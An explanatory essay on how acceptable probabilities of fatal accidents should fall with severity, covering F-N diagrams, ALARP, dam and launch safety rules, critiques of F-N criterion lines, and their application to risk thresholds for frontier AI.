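# Acceptable probabilities for serious harms: how they should fall with severity, and how certain the estimates can be

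## What a limit on probability says, and the shapes it can take

Chemical plants, dams, aircraft and nuclear power stations can all kill people, and nobody can eliminate that risk. Governments and engineers therefore limit how probable a harm may be, and they nearly always set lower limits for worse harms. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, published limits of this kind for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended them to other industries. Researchers have since proposed similar limits for advanced AI, but the companies that build it have mostly set their limits on what a model can do.

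Such a limit needs a rule for how it changes with the severity of the harm, and evidence good enough to show whether a risk meets it. If a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten deaths is acceptable, someone still has to decide what chance of ten thousand deaths, or of the death of everyone alive, would be acceptable. A limit of one in a billion is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell whether the true probability is one in a billion or one in a hundred.

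### Risk and the limit curve

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, whereas in everyday speech the word often means only the chance of something bad. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* defines a risk as the likelihood that a hazard will cause its adverse effects, together with a measure of those effects. The EU's AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

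*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts how two international standards define risk. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The paper relies mainly on the safety standard for AI because the aim is to protect human life. A limit on probability also needs the safety definition, because an "effect on objectives" doesn't specify a severity of harm for the limit to apply to.

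Severity here means the size of a harm, usually counted in deaths, and N stands for it. The definitions say that probability and severity combine without saying how. The usual answer is to multiply them, and Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, calls risk, technically, the product of the two. The product is the expected harm. A 1-in-1,000 chance of ten deaths comes to 0.01 expected deaths, and so does a 1-in-100,000 chance of a thousand deaths. Someone who cares only about the product should be indifferent between those two. Someone who thinks that one accident with a thousand deaths is worse than a hundred accidents with ten deaths each will want a different way of combining them. (Habli himself does not think the arithmetic settles what is acceptable. He calls that a social judgement, which depends on "to whom and given what else".)

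A limit curve is a rule that gives, for each severity, the highest probability that the rule's maker will accept. Most of the curves in the literature belong to one family:

p = C/N^α

p is the highest acceptable probability, C is a constant that sets how strict the rule is overall, and the exponent α sets how fast the limit falls as severity grows. If the number of deaths is ten times higher, the limit falls to one tenth when α = 1 and to one hundredth when α = 2.

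Suppose a regulator accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people. That fixes only one point on the curve. If the regulator then chooses α = 1, C must be 0.01, because 0.01/10 is 1 in 1,000. If α = 2, C must be 0.1, because 0.1/100 is also 1 in 1,000. Both rules give the same limit for an accident that kills ten people, but different limits for all larger accidents.

The starting figure is close to real practice. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) treats an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. Fifty divided by 5,000 is 0.01, so the British limit lies on the same α = 1 curve as the invented figure. HSE based the limit on the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk there just tolerable after Parliament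 discussed it and the operators made improvements, so the limit reflects a political decision about one place. HSE warns that it may not carry over to very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

### Reading an F-N diagram

Engineers usually draw these limits on an F-N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. Both axes are logarithmic, with each equal step multiplying the quantity by ten, so one diagram can show accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill ten thousand.

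*Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online textbook from the Dutch university TU Delft, builds such a diagram for a system with only two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 per year. The other kills 100 and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. At N = 10 the curve is at 0.011, because both accidents kill at least 10 people. Just past 10 deaths it drops to 0.001, since only the larger accident still counts, and past 100 it drops to zero. The area under the curve, measured on linear axes, is 10 × 0.011 + 90 × 0.001 = 0.2 deaths per year. Multiplying each accident's probability by its deaths and adding the results also gives 0.2, so the area equals the expected harm.

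To test the system, an engineer plots the limit over the staircase and checks that the staircase stays below it everywhere. The Delft system exceeds the invented limit with α = 1 at both corners. At ten deaths, the limit is 0.001 and the system's probability is 0.011, eleven times the limit. At 100 deaths, the system's probability is ten times the limit.

Because F covers accidents with N "or more" deaths, two systems that just meet the same limit can have different expected harms. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineering consultant Niels Peter Høj uses a limit with α = 1 and C = 0.01, as in the invented example. A system with one possible accident that just meets this limit has an expected harm of 0.01 deaths per year, whatever the size of the accident. A system whose F-N curve touches the limit at every whole number of deaths from 1 to 1,000 has an expected harm of about 0.075 deaths per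 year. This is the sum of 0.01/N over those values of N, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000 is about 7.5.

Høj concludes that engineers should not use such lines to evaluate risk at all. That seems right for a complicated plant if the line is the only test and expected harm is what matters. The conclusion applies less to a limit curve for one kind of accident with one severity, where "N deaths" and "N deaths or more" have the same probability. The invented example is such a case, so p and F are interchangeable in it.

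### Per what, and for whom

A limit of "one in a thousand" can't be applied without a unit. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of limits from different industries, shows how much the units vary. It lists American guidance of below one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic aircraft failure, while the limits for rocket launches apply per launch. The strictest class of electronic safety system may fail once in every 10,000 times it is needed, if it is needed rarely, or once in 100 million hours if it runs continuously. American bridges have a target failure probability of roughly 1 in 4,300 over their whole life, or about 1 in 320,000 per year for a typical 75-year life.

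Comparing such numbers without converting them leads to mistakes. At a failure rate of one in a billion per flight-hour, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year has a 1-in-100 chance of the failure each year. That is ten times the chance allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year, although the per-hour number is a million times smaller. Risk also accumulates over time. A regulator who accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident per year for fifty years accepts a nearly 5% chance that it happens at some point. Risk accumulates across decisions too, so a company that releases ten AI models a year, each with a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of some disaster, runs a chance of about 1 in 100 per year.

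A limit on probability needs a defined scope as well as a unit. Individual risk is the probability that one particular person dies, while societal risk concerns accidents that kill many people at once, whoever they are. HSE limits individual risk to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. Its 50-death criterion is a societal limit.

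A risk that looks small for each individual can add up to a large total. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter from the same textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. The expected toll is 0.01 deaths per year if the maker sells 1,000 of these cars, but 100 if it sells ten million. The public may well be furious at the larger toll, even though each driver's own risk is the same.

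Anyone who sets a societal limit must also define what counts as one source of risk. HSE's criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", which can be all of one company's chemical units within a site boundary, a cross-country pipeline, or a whole railway line that carries dangerous goods. A Dutch proposal instead sets a limit for the whole country and divides it among the sites. In the version that TU Delft works through, the constant C for each site is inversely proportional to the number of sites. If a country has 1,000 plants, each one is therefore allowed a tenth of what it would be allowed if there were 100.

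Where these boundaries are drawn can change the verdict on plants that have not changed. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates a counterexample from the 1997 critique named in its title. Two plants each face the limit F = 1/N. The first has an accident with ten deaths once in ten years on average, and the second has one with 100 deaths once a century, so each is exactly at its limit. Treating them as a single system and adding their limits gives a limit of 2/N. The combined frequency of accidents with at least ten deaths is then 0.11 a year, against a limit of 0.2, so two plants that were each barely tolerable become one system with nearly half its allowance to spare. Evans and Verlander call this incoherent, and it is a defect of the F-N test. A limit on expected harm would avoid this problem, because the expected deaths from each plant add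 up.

For AI, the corresponding choice is whether a limit covers one model, one company or the whole industry. Ten companies that each stay within a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year may together create a risk of about 1 in 100 per year.

### ALARP: two limits with a zone between them

British regulators use two limits on risk instead of a single line between safe and unsafe. Risks between the two limits must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

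HSE treats a risk above the upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. It treats a risk below the lower limit as broadly acceptable and would not usually ask for further reduction. For an individual, it sets the lower limit at a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. HSE calls the region between the limits "tolerable", which in its usage does not mean "acceptable". Society puts up with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, on condition that whoever runs the activity keeps reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

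That test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, and it deliberately favours safety. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a safety measure if the benefits exceed the cost. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefits. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

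Most cases lie between those. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for major chemical sites that the regulator has since withdrawn, the lower societal limit is a hundredth of the upper one. In the invented example, the upper limit for ten deaths is 1 in 1,000 per year, so the lower limit would be 1 in 100,000. A plant at 1 in 10,000 would be in the middle of the zone, with an expected harm of 0.001 deaths per year. A new valve that halved the probability would prevent 0.0005 deaths per year. The guidance values a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 money, so the valve's benefit is worth about £825 a year. The guidance also mentions a suggestion that costs might have to reach ten times the benefits, at the most, before they count as grossly disproportionate. At that ratio, the operator would have to buy the valve if it cost less than about £8,250 a year, and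 could decline if it cost more.

So a plant whose risk falls between the two limits meets the upper one but may still not be doing enough. Arguments about the shape of a limit curve are mostly about the upper limit, so from here on "limit" on its own means the upper limit.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) for frontier AI, notes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The paper suggests that ALARP could ease this difficulty, since the owner of a risk may go ahead once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate. It is hard to see how this helps if the severity really is infinite. The test compares the cost of a measure with the harm it would prevent, and any reduction in the probability of an infinite harm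 is worth an infinite amount, so no cost would be too high. Giving N a finite value, such as the eight billion people now alive, removes the difficulty.

### What "linear", "asymptotic" and "discontinuous" mean

These words overlap in meaning, though people who discuss how the limit should fall tend to use them as if they named three rival shapes.

"Linear" nearly always refers to the proportional limit, p = C/N. On ordinary axes this is not a straight line at all. It is a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens out, getting ever closer to zero without touching it. It becomes straight on the logarithmic axes of an F-N diagram, because taking logarithms of p = C/N^α gives log p = log C − α log N, the equation of a line with slope −α. A proportional limit has slope −1, and a limit with α = 2 is also straight but twice as steep. (A limit that was straight on ordinary axes would have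 to hit zero at some finite number of deaths and would amount to a ban beyond it. That is not what people mean by a linear limit.)

"Asymptotic" has at least three meanings. In the simplest, the acceptable probability approaches zero as severity grows without bound. Every curve of the form C/N^α with α above zero does this, including the proportional limit, so a limit can be both "asymptotic" in this sense and "linear".

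A second meaning is that the limit levels off at some positive probability. This happens when there is a probability floor, below which people ignore a possible harm however severe it is. If the invented example with α = 1 has a floor of one in a million per year, the limit falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises to 10,000, then stays at the floor. The limit for an event that would kill all eight billion people is therefore still one in a million per year, which allows 8,000 expected deaths per year, compared with 0.01 for the ten-death accident.

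The word can also describe a limit that falls steeply towards zero as severity nears some finite value. One example is p = (0.01/N) × (1 − N/1,000). At ten deaths it gives almost exactly 1 in 1,000. At 500 deaths it gives 1 in 100,000, half of what the proportional limit would allow, and at 999 deaths about 1 in 100 million. It reaches zero at 1,000 deaths without a sudden step, but in practice it forbids the same things as a ban.

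A discontinuous limit has a step, which may be a drop from one positive probability to a lower one, as when a rule sorts harms into classes and gives each class its own number. Or the step may be a severity cut-off, a size of harm at and above which no probability above zero is acceptable. HSE comes close to endorsing a cut-off when it writes that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. It does not say at how many deaths the cut-off would fall.

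Several limits can also apply at once, in which case the strictest one applies at each severity. An individual limit is flat, because the risk allowed for one person does not depend on how many others would die. In TU Delft's worked example for a Dutch polder, an area that dikes protect from flooding, the individual limit allows a flood with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, and the societal limit is 0.11/N². The flat limit is stricter up to about 33 deaths and the falling one is stricter above that, so the combined curve has a kink at that point but no jump.

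The substantive disagreements are about how fast the limit should fall as severity rises, whether it should level off, and whether it should break at some severity. Regulators differ even on how fast it should fall. HSE's withdrawn guidance extended the 50-death point along a slope of −1, while the Dutch criterion for industrial sites has α = 2. The table applies these choices to the invented example. All three rules start from a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of ten deaths, and the last column follows the proportional limit up to a severity cut-off at 1,000 deaths.

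| Deaths (N) | Proportional, α = 1 | Steeper, α = 2 | α = 1 with a severity cut-off at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) | 0 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million) | 10⁻¹³ (1 in 10 trillion) | 0 |
| 8 billion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² (1 in 800 billion) | 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ (about 1 in 600 billion billion) | 0 |

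In the α = 1 column, the expected harm at the limit is 0.01 deaths per year for every accident size, from ten deaths to eight billion. In the α = 2 column, it falls from 0.01 deaths per year at ten deaths to 0.0001 at a thousand and about a hundred-billionth at eight billion. A steeper limit gives extra weight to large accidents in the sense that it permits less expected harm from them. The last column permits a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident with 999 deaths and zero for one with 1,000.

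The choice of exponent hardly matters near the starting point. The first two rules differ by a factor of two at 20 deaths, which is well within the error of most risk estimates, but by a factor of 800 million at eight billion deaths.

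## Letting probability fall in proportion to severity

The argument for a proportional limit assumes that a death is equally bad whether the person dies alone or with a thousand others. One accident that kills a thousand people is then as bad as a hundred accidents that kill ten each, so a regulator should accept it only at a hundredth of the probability allowed for an accident that kills ten. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, reports a moral version of this argument, which she does not wholly share. It holds that officials have a duty to save as many lives as they can with the money they have, and that an official who spends more to prevent each death in a large accident values those victims above people who die one at a time.

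Suppose a regulator can remove only one of two hazards. Each year, the first has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing ten people, which is 0.01 expected deaths, and the second has a 1-in-200,000 chance of killing a thousand, which is 0.005. A regulator who counts all deaths equally removes the first. But if the regulator weights each accident by the square of its deaths, as a limit with α = 2 implies, the first hazard scores 0.1 and the second scores 5, so the regulator removes the second. That choice leaves twice as many expected deaths, so over many such choices more people would die.

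This can happen under any weighting except the proportional one. Let w(N) be the weight that someone gives an accident with N deaths, scaled so that w(1) = 1. If w(N) is higher than N for some N, an N-death accident with probability p gets a higher score than a one-death accident whose probability is between p × N and p × w(N), although the one-death accident has more expected deaths. If w(N) is lower than N, a one-death accident whose probability is between p × w(N) and p × N gets the higher score, although the N-death accident has more expected deaths. So anyone who wants the fewest expected deaths in every choice has to weight accidents in proportion to their deaths.

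A proportional limit doesn't achieve that minimum by itself. Two plants may each have an expected harm of 0.01 deaths per year, yet one could halve its risk for £10,000 and the other only for £10 million. Fewest people die if the money goes wherever a pound prevents the most expected deaths, and a regulator needs estimates in a common unit to direct it there more than it needs a limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, concede that this also applies to AI. A company that states its risks from cyberattacks and from biological weapons in the same unit can set the same limit for both and divide its safety spending consistently, but it could also divide the spending using the estimates alone. Their main argument for also having a limit is that it deals directly with harm to society, and so may bring a company's conduct closer to what society cares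 about. They add that a limit helps to ensure that someone acts on the estimates.

Proportional weighting also follows from what people would pay to protect themselves. Linnerooth-Buyer compares three hazards that each threaten the same 1,000 people. In the first, each person has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, as with heart disease. In the second, there is a 1-in-10 chance of a release that would give each person a 1-in-100 chance of dying. In the third, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 1,000 die together. In every case, the expected harm is one death and each person's chance of dying is 1 in 1,000. If people care only about their own survival, they will pay the same amount to remove any of the three hazards, and an economist who adds up these amounts should rank the hazards equally. Linnerooth-Buyer objects that people often care about more than their own survival.

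### A slope of −1 in practice: American dams

The US Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western states that could endanger people if they failed. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) give a guideline for a dam's annual chance of failure, based on how many people the failure would kill. For up to ten deaths, the guideline is 1 in 10,000. From ten to 1,000 deaths, it falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, which keeps the expected harm at 0.001 deaths per year. A dam that could kill 100 people therefore has a guideline of 1 in 100,000. Above 1,000 deaths, the guideline stays at 1 in a million.

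The guideline is therefore proportional only on the slope in the middle, where it allows an expected harm of 0.001 deaths per year. It allows 0.0001 at one death and 0.01 at 10,000 deaths. The Bureau included the second flat section partly because dams with a failure probability already below one in a million would otherwise compete for funds with dams that are far more likely to fail. On the slope, the Bureau is ten times stricter than the curve that runs through HSE's 50-death limit. Dam authorities in Australia and Canada have also used the figure of 0.001.

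The Bureau of Reclamation's *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) explains the falling line by society's aversion to single large accidents, not by the moral argument. More than a hundred people may die on American roads in a day without most people hearing of it, whereas an airliner crash that killed as many would make international news. This aversion could justify a line steeper than −1, but a slope of −1 in expected deaths gives large accidents no extra weight. By 2022 the Bureau thought the exact slope mattered less than holding dams that could cause mass casualties to a higher standard. Its practice shows that a public body can apply a proportional rule for years, but not that the rule is right.

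The Bureau of Reclamation's arithmetic follows the proportional view closely. Its engineers list the ways a dam could fail, estimate the yearly probability and the deaths for each, multiply, and add the results. Suppose a dam has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of failing through internal erosion, where seeping water carries soil away, and that this would kill 60 people. It also has a 1-in-250,000 chance per year of failing when a flood overtops it, which would kill 200. The expected harms are 0.0006 and 0.0008 deaths per year. Each is below the guideline of 0.001, but their total of 0.0014 is above it. Before the 2011 revision, the Bureau compared normal operation, floods and earthquakes with the guideline separately, so this dam would have passed. It switched to the total because the separate comparisons made it hard to compare dams.

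### Adding hazards and repeating decisions

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, made the same change. It used to apply three separate limits to each launch: 30 expected casualties (deaths and serious injuries) per million launches from falling debris, 30 from toxic gas, and 30 from the distant effects of a blast. A launch with 29 from each would pass, although its total of 87 was more than twice that of a launch that failed with 40 from debris alone. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit on their sum of 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches.

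This change raised the effective limit by about two-thirds, from a possible total of 90 in a million to 149 in a million. The new limit is nominally 100 in a million, but the FAA decided that the calculations were too uncertain to justify more than one significant figure, so anything up to 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. The FAA justified the change mainly by noting that the US Air Force had made over 5,000 launches under the old limit before relaxing its own, and that NASA had followed a similar course. It also expected that having fewer waivers to process would save it and the industry $8.3 million to $16.7 million.

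In the same rule, the FAA replaced the single limit on a reusable spacecraft's whole mission with one limit for launch and another for reentry. It argued that these are separate events, since a craft that fails on the way up never attempts a planned return. A suborbital flight, which has to come down a few minutes later, keeps a single limit. Because expected casualties add, the limit for an orbital mission that goes up and comes back is now effectively 2 in 10,000, with 1 in 10,000 for each phase.

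Repeating a decision has the same effect as adding hazards. If each of n decisions has an independent probability p of causing some disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Koessler and colleagues discuss limits for single decisions by AI companies, such as whether to release a model, and give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. Suppose 30 companies each release ten models a year, and every release carries that increase. The chance that at least one of the 300 releases leads to someone acquiring a biological weapon is then about 3% a year. Over ten years and 3,000 releases, it is about 26%, even though every company has stayed within its limit. To hold the whole industry to 0.01% a year, a regulator would have to limit each release to about 1 in 3 million.

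The formula assumes that the releases are independent, but they may well not be, since companies copy each other's methods and could share a flaw. The expected number of such weapons, however, is n × p, or 0.03 a year, whether the 300 releases fail independently or all fail together. A regulator who adds up expected deaths can therefore ignore the dependence between decisions, as long as the harms accumulate. Once the harms are large enough to overlap, the sum overstates the toll because it counts some people's deaths more than once.

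### The total under a cumulative line

Høj's comparison of two systems showed that a line of slope −1 on an F-N diagram does not keep the total expected harm at C, because F is the frequency of accidents with N *or more* deaths.

Take a system whose curve follows the line F(N) = C/N exactly. The frequency of accidents of about size N is the rate at which F falls there, which is C/N². Multiplying by N gives the expected deaths from accidents of that size, C/N. Adding these up from a to b deaths means integrating:

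∫ (C/N) dN = C ln(b/a)

For a tenfold band of severity, b is 10a, so the expected number of deaths per year is C ln 10, or about 2.3 C, wherever the band begins. With C = 0.01, accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people happen 0.0009 times a year and kill about 26 people on average, so they cause about 0.023 deaths per year. Accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000 people are a tenth as frequent and ten times as deadly, so they also cause about 0.023 deaths per year.

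Each further band adds the same amount, so the total depends on the largest accident the analyst considers. For accidents that kill between one and 1,000 people, the total is 0.069 deaths per year, close to the 0.075 that Høj reached by summing over whole numbers. It rises to 0.14 if the range extends to a million deaths, and to 0.23 if it extends to eight billion. Over that widest range, a regulator who drew the line believing it held expected harm to 0.01 deaths per year would be wrong by a factor of 23.

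The largest possible accident at a chemical plant with 2,000 neighbours is known, so the error is modest and easy to correct. For AI there is no agreed largest accident, so two analysts could use the same line and permit quite different totals. Regulators can avoid this by limiting the sum, as the Bureau of Reclamation does on the sloping part of its chart and the FAA does for launches. A regulator who also wants a line can divide the total among the bands. Keeping the sum at 0.01 across all sizes up to eight billion would require a C of about 0.00044.

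### Evans and Verlander's case against F-N limits

The cumulative total is one reason to distrust F-N lines as limits, but in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) raised a more fundamental objection. As Evans and Høj explain it, the F-N test reduces a whole system to one number, v, the highest ratio of the system's curve to the limit at any number of deaths. The system passes if v is 1 or less. Using this test to choose between designs means picking the one with the lowest v. This is a minimax rule, which minimises the worst ratio and ignores the rest of the curve.

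Suppose the limit is 0.01/N and a company has two designs for a plant. The first has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a probability of 0.00011 per year. The limit at 100 deaths is 0.0001, so v is 1.1 and the design fails. The second has four possible accidents, which would kill 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people and have yearly frequencies of 0.009, 0.0009, 0.00009 and 0.00001. Its curve touches the limit at all four sizes but never crosses it, so v is 1 and the design passes. The second design's expected harm is 0.037 deaths per year, compared with 0.011 for the first.

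Evans and Verlander thought inconsistency a worse fault than this. They required that two systems that are each intolerable should also be intolerable together, and likewise for tolerable systems. The F-N test can break this rule even when both plants are well over their limits. For example, one plant might have a 1.5-in-1,000 chance per year of killing ten people, and another a 1.5-in-10,000 chance of killing 100. Each is 50% over a limit of 0.01/N. If they are treated as one system, their limits add to 0.02/N. The frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths is then 0.00165, against a limit of 0.002, and for 100 or more it is 0.00015, against 0.0002. The combined system passes although each plant failed, because the ten-death plant had an unused allowance for 100-death accidents. On expected deaths, the plants fail both separately, with 0.015 each against 0.01, and together, with 0.03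 against 0.02.

A regulator could hold the merged system to the original limit of 0.01/N instead of adding the limits. Merging would then make the test stricter, and two plants that each barely passed would fail when assessed as one system.

Evans and Verlander proposed minimising expected disutility instead. Expected disutility is the sum of each accident's probability multiplied by its disutility, a number for how bad the accident is. This rule is consistent under merging, but that doesn't by itself show that acceptable probability should fall in proportion to severity. A regulator who set disutility at N², where N is the number of deaths, would also get consistent sums and would be strongly averse to catastrophes. So their argument counts against F-N lines of every slope but doesn't determine the exponent of N.

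The next step in the argument for proportionality concerns what counts as one accident. The Bureau of Reclamation assigns risk to each dam facility, not to a city that lies where two dammed rivers meet. Suppose an earthquake breaks a dam on each river and each flood kills 100 people in that city. An analyst can record one accident with 200 deaths or two with 100 each. If disutility is N, the total is 200 either way. If it is N², the total is 40,000 for one accident and 20,000 for two. Only a disutility proportional to deaths never depends on this choice. Someone who is averse to catastrophes can reply that the choice matters, because losing 200 people in a night is different for a city from losing them in two floods years apart. But they then have to define an accident, which may be easy enough for floods but is much harder for a wave of cyberattacks that all exploit one AI model.

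### F-N lines as a guide to judgement

An F-N curve still gives information that a single expected number leaves out. An expected harm of 0.01 deaths per year may mean one death a century or a thousand deaths once in 100,000 years, and a regulator may want to know which before deciding. Evans and Verlander's objections apply to using the curve as a pass-or-fail test, and are much weaker against using it alongside other evidence.

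The Bureau of Reclamation treated its own line this way from the start. It avoided the words "criteria" and "tolerable risk", and described a dam above the line as one with "increasing justification" for reducing the risk or understanding it better. Experience supported this caution, since in several cases a first estimate put a dam in the zone for expedited action and engineers lowered the estimate significantly after looking more closely.

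The line's original developers had warned that an estimate just below it justified action almost as strongly as one just above. But as other people took over the guidelines, the Bureau came to recommend action for dams above the line and none for dams below it, and it set priorities by sorting the estimates in a spreadsheet. Since 2011 it has required a written argument for each decision, explaining the estimates together with the dam's design, condition and past performance. Under the current guidelines, engineers may leave a dam above the line as it is if they can make a well-founded case for doing so, and they may propose work on a dam below it.

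This seems a sensible way to treat an uncertain estimate, but the Bureau is a public owner judging its own dams. A company with a product to release has more to gain from interpreting the estimate generously. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate, and they see this as a reason to favour limits, which are set in advance. Limits give less protection against this incentive when the company has more room for judgement.

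### What a count of expected deaths leaves out

Expected deaths say nothing about how fairly a risk is spread. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that a preference for sharing risk evenly conflicts with the proportional view and also with catastrophe aversion. Two people are enough to show why. Suppose that either one of them dies for certain, or each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected toll is one death both ways. Most people would probably call the second arrangement fairer, but it brings a 25% chance that both die, in exchange for a 25% chance that neither does. Someone who prefers it and looks only at the number of deaths must be willing to gamble with that number. In terms of a limit curve, fairness of this kind pulls α below 1, while catastrophe aversion pulls it above. (When researchers put a choice of this kind to people, in *Equity and Public Risk: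 Some Empirical Results* (1982), the majority leaned towards catastrophe aversion.)

Drawing lots to decide which of two people dies gives both the same chance, but exactly one still dies. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, therefore separate the fairness of the process from the fairness of the resulting deaths, and build a model that scores both alongside the number of deaths. A defender of proportionality can accept this by giving fairness its own term, or its own limit on individual risk, while still weighting each death equally.

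Linnerooth-Buyer points to a concern that is harder to factor in: people may object to one event deciding the fate of a whole group, even when nobody's own chance of dying is higher, because they want some control over the risks they run. She thinks this is easier to defend than an aversion to large numbers of deaths as such, since it does not imply that a life is worth more when many others are lost with it.

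Large accidents also do damage beyond the deaths. In February 2017 the spillway at Oroville Dam in California failed, though the dam itself did not breach. The authorities evacuated more than 180,000 people, and rebuilding cost over $1 billion. The incident led the Bureau of Reclamation to start assessing incidents at its own dams that are unlikely to kill anyone directly. A limit based only on deaths would give such an event a severity of zero. Keeney's *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980) separates the direct personal impact of deaths from their indirect impact on society, and Høj recommends that engineers model the indirect consequences explicitly instead of steepening the line to account for them. This is the proportional view's best answer to the intuition that one accident with a thousand deaths is worse than a hundred accidents with ten deaths each. If the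 single accident is worse, it should cause some further harm, such as a ruined city or a collapse of trust, which an analyst can try to measure and add.

Besides the limit of 1 in 10,000 on expected casualties, the FAA's current launch rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, require separate protection against "high consequence" events. This requirement applies even if a rocket's worst failure is improbable enough to keep expected casualties under the limit. An operator can meet it by being able to abort the flight, by showing that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened, or by demonstrating enough reliability to satisfy the FAA.

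## Requiring probability to fall faster than severity rises

The FAA limits expected casualties from launches and adds a second test to guard against the worst accidents. A regulator can instead build the extra protection into the limit curve by choosing an exponent α above 1. This choice expresses catastrophe aversion, which means giving one accident with many deaths more weight than many smaller accidents that kill the same number of people in total.

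Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, illustrate this with the US President and Vice President, who do not fly together. Suppose every flight has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing. If the two leaders share a plane, there is a one-in-a-million chance that both die. If they take separate planes, the chance that one of them dies is about two in a million, but the chance that both die is only one in a trillion. Expected deaths are the same either way. Flying separately makes sense because losing both leaders at once harms the country beyond the two deaths themselves. But simultaneous deaths are not always worse than separate ones. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, a family of four should all board the same plane, because that nearly removes the chance that some of them survive to mourn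 the others.

An extreme event can destroy the institutions that would normally deal with it, a point Rheinberger and Treich take from the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener. After an accident that kills ten people, hospitals can still treat the injured and the bereaved can still sue. Courts would probably not operate after a large asteroid impact, and the Maldives could not fully insure against the sinking of their islands. Another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein, compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million. The expected harm is the same, but he would deal with the second hazard first, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

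Sunstein's claim is plausible at that scale, but it is little help in judging whether an accident with 100 deaths is more than ten times as bad as one with ten. With a constant exponent of α = 1.5, going from one death to ten multiplies the weight by about 32, and so does going from ten million deaths to 100 million. The argument from ruined institutions supports extra weight only for disasters large enough to ruin them.

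### Where the exponents came from

The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed one of the earliest limit curves in 1967 to help decide where nuclear reactors could be built. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, explains that Farmer began with a line of slope −1 on logarithmic axes, then replaced it with a steeper one. Along the steeper line, p^0.66 × x is constant, where p is the probability of an accident and x is its severity. This makes p proportional to 1/x^1.5, so a tenfold increase in severity requires a probability about 32 times lower.

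Farmer measured severity in curies of radioactivity released, not in deaths, so his exponent applies to deaths only if deaths rise in proportion to the release. If a release ten times larger killed 32 times as many people, the probability his line allows would be inversely proportional to deaths, and the line would include no catastrophe aversion.

The same line is also compatible with two different attitudes to risk. One person might weight an accident by x^1.5 and multiply by its probability as usual. Momal instead reads Farmer as leaving x unchanged and giving small probabilities more weight than an expected value would. Both readings produce the same limit curve, but they assign different values to making a reactor safer. If an operator cuts the probability of an accident to a tenth, the risk falls by a factor of ten on the first reading and only about 4.7 on Momal's.

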